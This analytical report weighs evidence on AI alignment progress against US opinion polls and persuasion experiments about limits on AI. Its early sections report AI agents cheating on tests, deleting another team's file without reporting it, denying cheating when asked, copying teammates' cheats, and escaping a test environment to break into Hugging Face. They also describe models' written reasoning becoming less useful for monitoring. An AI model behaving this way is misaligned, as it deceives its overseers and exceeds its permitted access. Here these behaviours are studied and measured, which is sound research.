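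Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at the same company, was less encouraging. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some of the kinds of training Kutasov's team tried carried over and others didn't. Nobody seems able to predict which kinds will, so developers have to train the model and then test it on something unfamiliar. That works only if they can think of the right tests and recognise a failure.

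The second condition is getting harder to meet. Developers rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason the team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. It now favours work that could help within 6 to 18 months, including ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

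### Alignment research done by AI

Headcount also becomes a worse measure of effort once AI systems do some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the scores and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers with up to eight hours each did worse, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

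Eight hours is short for a research problem, so the comparison somewhat favors the agents. This is still the best evidence that part of alignment has become more tractable, because a few more chips can now do work that used to need scarce people. That part consists of problems where a benchmark can show whether a fix worked. The researchers chose them for that reason, and contrast them with tasks such as supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors, where a mistaken human judgement could let an agent's errors through. In its summary of the work, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to measuring common failures, "enormously challenging".

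### How often agents cheat

Cheating, or reward hacking, means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test for it. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

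The table gives some results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
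| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

One of the most capable models in the world cheats least, so greater capability doesn't have to mean more cheating. But a developer can still release a model that cheats in most runs, which supports the argument that good methods don't help unless companies use them. It is also much easier for a regulator to demand a cheating rate below 5% when two companies have already achieved it.

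An agent that rarely cheats can still pose a serious risk. If it cheats in 0.8% of a million similar tasks, it cheats 8,000 times. Most of those cases would do little harm, but the rate doesn't measure how harmful the worst one would be. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

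The result also depends on who is testing and how. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. Gray Swan's newer results are consistent with this, because a model that cheats in one run out of a hundred still counts as having cheated. The newer results also don't prove that models improved between July and December, because the tasks were different.

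### What happens when agents work together

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out what happens when agents can see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could be honest, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

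Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record included a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of those who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 learned from it how to pass and cheated too.

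Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over using only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

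Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in one experiment. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another group found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

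All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the study doesn't measure how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use. It does show that an agent's good score when working alone is weak evidence of how it will behave in a team. A regulator who wanted to set a maximum cheating rate would have to specify the team as well as the model.

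### What experts think

Experts disagree more about future AI models than about today's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about the future. He would probably choose the considered values of the model Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human. He expects the difficulty to lie in systems that nobody has built yet, so better scores on today's tests would do little to change his mind.

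*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) gives a broader but older picture, based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, and most wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority, but they were divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They answered before AI agents became common, and they were asked what speed they preferred, not whether a law should enforce it.

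Specialists in AI policy have agreed on much more, at least about what companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) received answers from 51 experts at AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, and 98% agreed that leading AI developers should let third parties audit their models. Two years later, California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53. Expert agreement that a measure is wise is poor evidence that it is feasible, so a useful survey would need separate questions about each.

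### Why the results don't add up to a comparison

Alignment researchers measure how often models behave badly, while people who follow governance mostly count documents and events. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for example, covers national strategies, legislation, congressional hearings, regulations and public spending on AI. A strategy for attracting data centres adds as much to such a count as one for restraining their owners. There is also no common unit for comparing one more law with a four-point drop in a cheating rate.

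Converting a better test score or a new law into a share of the risk removed takes several steps. An alignment method that improves test scores reduces risk only if the good behaviour carries over to real use and to much more capable systems, and if companies adopt the method. For a new law to reduce risk, it must cover the dangerous activity, stay in force, and provide extra time that somebody uses well.

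An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these steps. Suppose a training method would remove half of the risk if it worked on superintelligence and everyone used it. It has a 30% chance of working, and the developers who would adopt it account for half of the risk. The expected reduction is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5% of the risk. Suppose also that a cap would remove 40% of the risk if it held. It has a 15% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 50% chance of holding. Its expected reduction is 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.5, or 3%. If the research costs $200 million and the campaign $20 million, the campaign removes four times as much risk per dollar. But if the cap's chance of passing is 3% instead of 15%, the research removes slightly more risk per dollar.

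The experiments above inform only the early steps of the technical calculation. They give some evidence about whether good behaviour carries over between situations, but very little about whether it carries over to superintelligence. The number of laws passed gives some evidence about the chance of passing a similar law, but a cap would be unlike the laws already passed.

A fair comparison would ask the same people the same question about political limits and technical alignment, such as how much spending $100 million on each over three years would change the chance of losing control of AI by 2040. The panel would need both alignment researchers and people who have passed or defeated laws, because each group is likely to know the obstacles in its own field and overlook those in the other. It should also state its assumptions about how much opponents would spend in response and how soon dangerous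 systems will arrive.

Forecasts of a pause, treaty or binding cap could supply some of the missing probabilities, but only if the forecasting question specifies which countries the rule must bind, what it must restrict and for how long. Otherwise a six-month moratorium in one state might count the same as a global treaty. Even precise forecasts of the risk with and without a limit can mislead about what the limit would achieve. Suppose forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if the major powers sign a treaty and 15% if they don't. The treaty might still reduce the risk, because governments would be most likely to sign one after a frightening accident, when the danger was already higher. To estimate the treaty's own effect, forecasters would have to compare two worlds that had the same accident and differed only in whether the governments signed.

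## What opinion polls show about support for limits

A limit is easier to pass and keep if voters want it. In the many polls of Americans about AI in 2025 and 2026, most respondents wanted slower development and stricter rules. Far fewer wanted development to stop, and hardly any named AI as the main reason for their vote.

### Unease about speed

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8% too slowly. The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September 2026. They came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, which is generally more reliable than a panel of people who sign up online to answer surveys.

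Other pollsters got similar figures. In a poll for The Economist that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and TechRadar had reported a figure of 71% from an earlier YouGov poll. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, from early 2026, puts the figure at 6 in 10 registered voters, though Fox asked about the use of AI rather than its development.

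These results show that a campaign for limits would start with a sympathetic public, but not which limits that public would accept. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want schools and employers to adapt sooner, or companies to hold back voluntarily, rather than a law to slow it down.

### Slowing down or stopping

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, comes closer to a question about limits. Quinnipiac asked people which of four options for what American AI companies should do came closest to their own view. The option to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" got 30%, and slowing down got 47%. The other 23% picked one of the other two options or gave no answer.

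More than three-quarters therefore wanted a slower pace than the present one, but less than a third wanted a halt, even a conditional one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, has the same headline finding, that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is better news for supporters of pacing than for supporters of a pause. But Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, not what governments should require, so some of the 47% might be content with a voluntary slowdown.

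In another question, Quinnipiac did ask about compulsion, and found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. The last clause is meant to test whether people would still support the requirement if it had a drawback. But most respondents already thought AI was moving too fast, so they probably didn't see slower development as much of a drawback. A harder test would mention something people would miss, such as a new medical treatment or part of their retirement savings.

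People see benefits in advanced AI that they might lose under limits. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, which could do the work of skilled professionals. Bryson Gillette ran the survey from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

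The survey is best known for classing 64% of adults as "not bought in" to developing "superhuman" AI, its term for superintelligence, under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the breakdown as 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people could make it safe and control it. (FLI donates to Transformer's publisher.) So the 64% combines supporters of a permanent ban, like the one in Senator Sanders's bill, with people who might accept superintelligence if alignment research succeeded.

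Just under two-thirds of the same sample supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. That is about twice the 30% who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll a year later. Opinion may have changed, but the question format probably explains much of the gap. FLI's respondents rated each approach separately, and nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of the sample must have supported both. Quinnipiac made people choose one option, and many who would accept a pause presumably preferred a slowdown.

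### The alternative matters more than the ban

The clearest evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It offered the same policies in different pairs to show how support for a ban depends on the alternative.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
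|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

The ban would apply to AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Support for it was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. A campaigner could accurately quote either figure. Most of the ban's supporters in the first case seem to have wanted some kind of rule and chosen the only one available.

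Legislators usually have options between a ban and nothing. Opponents of a strict bill can propose a milder one, or offer to drop their opposition if its sponsors remove the strictest parts, as happened with the audits in California's SB 53. If the institute's figures are right, the milder bill would satisfy much of the public, which makes a strict cap harder to pass than a yes-or-no poll would suggest.

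The wording of the options also helped the standards win. The institute described them as guardrails against extreme risks, including bioweapons made with AI and AI that evades human control. The no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few people would defend that arrangement, and even many opponents of new AI laws would not.

The same respondents seemed to favor much stricter limits when they judged statements one at a time. The institute found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. Part of the gap between this 82% and the 21% who preferred a ban must come from the threshold, because "smarter than humans" is a more distant line than "more powerful than today's". But respondents could also agree with the statement without rejecting a competing policy.

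Frightening words don't always increase support. The AI Policy Institute (2026) asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support was lowest, at 59%, for federal testing for national security, and that question mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

### When the question mentions China

Opponents of limits often argue that limits would let China pull ahead. A Fox News poll from December 2025 included this argument in one of its answers (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that would manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

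AP-NORC's September poll found similar results. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Most Americans evidently still favor caution when a rival is mentioned.

Neither question tests support for limits very hard, however, because a voter can favour a "careful approach" while assuming that the United States will stay ahead anyway. The strongest form of the objection is that American developers would stop while Chinese ones continued, and none of these questions described that situation.

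Support for international measures is also weaker. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 26% opposed it, a much narrower lead than for domestic testing or standards. A treaty that constrained American companies would presumably have less support than coordination.

### What moved and what didn't

Polls from different firms are a poor measure of change because each firm words its questions differently. In three polls, Quinnipiac has asked the same question about whether AI will do more harm than good, or more good than harm, in people's day-to-day lives.

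| Date of Quinnipiac release | More harm than good | More good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

The March figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March. The eleven-point rise since the previous April is too large to be chance. The two-point fall that followed is well within the March poll's margin of error of 3.3 points.

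Yet the September poll came after warnings about rogue AI agents, when people were already openly debating a slowdown. That month of alarm seems to have changed general opinion less than the previous year did. One possible reason is that the question is about everyday life. A person could become much more worried about a catastrophe without changing their mind about whether AI helps or harms them at work or at home. Quinnipiac's September question on human survival would better measure that fear. In response, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but without an earlier reading, nobody can tell whether the warnings raised that figure.

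Answers to other repeated questions also show that opinion of AI was worsening before September. In the year to March 2026, the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. So opinion can move in either direction, and a campaign should not assume that current attitudes will last.

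People also used AI more as they came to like it less. Between the April 2025 and March 2026 polls, the share who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Using AI more evidently hadn't reassured people, but it may make them reluctant to give up the tools they have. A cap on future models would not require them to.

### Jobs, electricity and loss of control

People have different worries about AI, and these lead to different laws. Jobs come up in nearly every poll. In AP-NORC's poll, people were about as likely to give high priority to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of respondents expected fewer jobs overall, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

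People feel more strongly about data centres close to home. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. By the start of November, opposition was 72% in another poll, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the previous year, according to a separate AP-NORC survey reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

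When Quinnipiac gave the opponents a list of possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of the listed reasons concerned AI itself, so the poll can't show how many opponents also feared AI. The AI Policy Institute's result suggests that some did, because support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included AI guardrails. Those guardrails included both worker retraining and protection against extreme risks, and the survey can't separate their effects.

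Of these figures, the one on education is the most relevant to children. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64% said AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier and higher than the share who said the same about daily life.

Many people worry about losing control of AI when a pollster brings it up, but misuse is the more common concern. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it.

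Of the worries people have about AI, only the fear of losing control leads directly to a capability limit. Someone worried about power bills can get what they want from a rule that makes data centres pay for their own electricity. Someone worried about misuse may be satisfied with testing and safeguards, and a worker may prefer retraining or a law on layoffs. A cap might help with all of these, since slower progress gives everyone more time, but its supporters would have to make that argument. They could also lose part of their coalition if a narrower law addressed that group's concern.

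### How much AI counts in an election

Polls before and after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave two very different impressions of how much voters cared.

When polls asked voters which issues mattered most, few chose AI. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI ranked last in its post-election survey of what drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports an October NBC News poll in which 3% considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. By comparison, PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy as the top issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy.

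By another measure, AI was one of the main issues of the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that exit polls found data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one.

Both can be true, because the questions work differently. Suppose a voter considers six issues major factors, with the cost of living first and data centres fifth. An exit poll that asks about each issue in turn counts this voter as caring about data centres, but a poll that asks for the single most important issue does not. Questions that ask voters to rate each issue make almost everything look important. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters told the Pew Research Center that the economy was very important to their vote, far more than would put it first.

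Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, argues that the rankings understate how much voters care about them. It points out that 3% is more than data centres would have received in 2024, and that some voters who named the cost of living were partly angry about electricity prices. That is plausible, and voters sided against data-centre development in nearly all of 41 local contests. But it makes the figures a less useful measure of concern about powerful AI, since people would still be angry about electricity prices if every model were perfectly safe.

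Republicans' votes are more informative than their rankings of issues. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Politicians have some reason to adjust their positions on data centres, because opposition is popular in both parties, but little reason to fear losing a seat over the issue. If a grievance this concrete rarely overrides party loyalty, a disagreement over research compute is unlikely to.

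A legislator who supports a cap may win some approval for it, even though AI is a low priority for voters. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The issue may also come to matter more, since 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents thought AI would become a more important political issue than it was in June.

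### Agreement between the parties

Republicans and Democrats disagree less about regulating AI than about most other regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. The largest gap on any measure was 11 points, for controls on AI exports, which more Republicans than Democrats supported. Barring states from regulating AI was unpopular in both parties. Among all voters, 16% wanted to bar them, 50% would let states act until Congress does, and 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely.

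The partisan gap is wider on whether AI is developing too quickly. AP-NORC found in September that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought it was. In YouGov's poll at the end of spring, the figures were 71% and 66%. The two firms use different samples and questions, so the comparison doesn't establish that the parties drifted apart over the summer, but it is a reason to watch for polarisation. If they did drift apart, one possible reason is that President Trump, as Fortune notes, pushed back against a slowdown. If the issue does polarise, a limit that one party passes will be more at risk when the other takes power.

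Polls conflict more on age. Concern in the AI Policy Institute's survey rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. AP-NORC found the reverse when it asked about speed, with people under 30 more worried than people over 60. Until someone explains the difference, neither result is a good basis for planning a campaign.

### Distrust of companies and of government

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. The public therefore sees voluntary promises as a weak substitute for law, and the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

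The same public doubts that government can handle AI well. In the Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share largely steady since 2023. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% Republicans. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

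These doubts matter more for a cap than for a disclosure law. A cap needs officials who can count computing power, inspect companies and decide when a model is dangerous. Voters who doubt those officials may not defend the cap when it first causes trouble. On who should decide whether and how companies build superhuman AI, FLI's respondents favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists over the companies. An independent scientific body might therefore make a limit easier to accept, though giving it real authority would raise the problems of secrecy and control that Carlsmith describes.

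### What a poll cannot show

Polls overstate support for limits on AI because respondents can agree to a proposal without giving anything up. For example, 86% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question did not specify how it would work, what it would cost or who would be allowed to use it. A bill would have to settle all of these, and each answer would give some people a reason to object.

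People can also agree with statements that seem to support opposite policies. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two beliefs are consistent, since a technology can do both, but supporters and opponents of limits could each quote only the figure that suits them.

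A poll's sponsor can get a number more useful to it by choosing what the question mentions. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, giving as examples "developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The result is hard to interpret because the question gives reasons to say yes and none to say no. Fox News publishes its own poll results with a warning that "question wording and order can influence results".

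Sponsors also choose how to summarise the answers. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for FLI's poll, quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This appears to be based on the finding that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. But the survey classed 16% as "bought in" to superhuman AI, meaning that they would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% as ambiguous. If so, the 95% includes many people who were undecided and some who favoured developing superhuman AI.

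The survey was worded more carefully than that headline, since its description of superhuman AI mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks. But most voters never read such a description before forming a view, so the respondents' answers show what people think after a short briefing.

In the FLI survey, 72% of people who scored well on a quiz about current AI capabilities did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored badly. Learning about AI may increase support for limits, but the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether someone had heard alarming news about AI. However, among people who work in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. Randomized experiments, unlike polls, can separate the effect of information from other differences between people who have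 it and people who don't.

None of the questions above described SB 27's compute cap or its deployment lag, so support for the bill can only be guessed from support for slowing down. Opponents will also describe the bill in their own way. All the respondents were American. Their views might help pass a law in California or Washington, but an agreement with China depends partly on what people and leaders there would accept.

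## Experiments on what changes people's minds

People who did well on the Future of Life Institute's AI quiz were less likely to support superhuman AI, but they may have read about AI because it already worried them. Researchers can avoid this problem with a randomized survey experiment, in which they show a message to a random half of the participants and then ask everyone the same questions. The two halves should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a large enough difference between their answers probably comes from the message.

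Detecting a small effect takes a large experiment. Suppose each half of the sample has 1,000 people and about 50% support a pause. Chance will often produce a gap of two or three points between the halves. By the usual statistical standard, only a gap of more than about 4.4 points counts as evidence that the message had an effect.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Some critics say warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, campaigners for a cap have a serious problem, because many of their potential allies care mainly about present harms.

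Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

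The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed average ratings.

| Belief about AI | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| Can cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

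Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures for existential harm and the +0.18 remained significant. The headlines therefore made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, by about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. The best evidence of distraction is the fall of 0.42, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it.

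Campaigners can apparently warn about losing control of AI without making people care less about present harms. But participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

The experiments provide less evidence about support for limits. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policy and a petition for responsible development, but their main results concern only beliefs about risk, and someone can come to think AI is more dangerous without wanting a law against it.

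### Jobs, children and a real incident

Many campaigners would rather talk about more immediate concerns than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

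This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against one another but can't show whether any of them changes anyone's mind. People might rank a message highest because it repeats what they already believe, and even the lowest-ranked message might persuade them. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people picked the theme's messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. Better-written messages about existential risk might also have ranked higher.

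Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public on AI, suggest that the extinction message did badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. They took these explanations from earlier psychological research and did not check them in the message test. Jobs were the winning theme, and people in the team's focus groups cared a great deal about their own. But they rarely saw jobs as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore win attention without winning support for a jobs law, let alone for a cap on AI research.

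Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests a possible way to make the larger danger believable. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part. Engagious ran one round in July and another in August, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and Engagious judged that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect.

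The result is plausible, since an event is harder to dismiss than a prediction by someone with a product to sell. But Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The August groups contained different people, and the script had changed in other ways too. For example, Engagious had replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising.

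The story also changed participants' support for policies less than it changed their beliefs. In the July round, participants had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, incident reports, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips, but none would cap the capabilities of American AI. Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, which suggests that supporters of a bill like SB 27 should explain what it does before calling it regulation.

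In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard event where Soares, MIRI's president, argued that superintelligence could cause extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin and the audience for about 48 more. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by one.

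Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This pattern suggests that early exposure to the subject affects people's estimates more than later exposure, though both groups are tiny.

The event had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, and one of the researchers was the speaker. People may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even in anonymous surveys. Only half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, so the figures don't describe the whole audience.

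### Arguments against limits

A campaign for limits also has to withstand its opponents' arguments. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, comes closer to a real debate than an ordinary poll does. The program gave 1,202 adults a briefing on each proposal and the strongest arguments for and against it, which experts on both sides had reviewed.

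Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against testing and auditing AI convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, but 79% in the end supported a government test for AI that makes important decisions about people, for example in healthcare or hiring. In a similar survey in March 2024, the figure was 81%. Many people evidently accept that regulation has drawbacks and support it anyway. However, everyone received the briefing, so nobody knows how they would have answered without it, and a test for hiring software is a much smaller demand than a cap.

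Lost cures may be a stronger argument against a cap than lost growth. Engagious tested an optimistic script about great gains in health, food production and the economy, and participants did not believe much of it. They also doubted that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners for limits, but the script came from a firm looking for ways to promote safety rules. Industry advertisers would have more money and a stronger motive to write a good one. For example, they could show a patient waiting for a particular treatment, which would be harder to dismiss than a general promise of great gains.

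Counter-arguments may work better on beliefs about extinction. PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, describes a survey of about 570 people. When they read only arguments for existential risk, their estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3%. When they also read counter-arguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The estimates also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so a change this small is weak evidence of persuasion.

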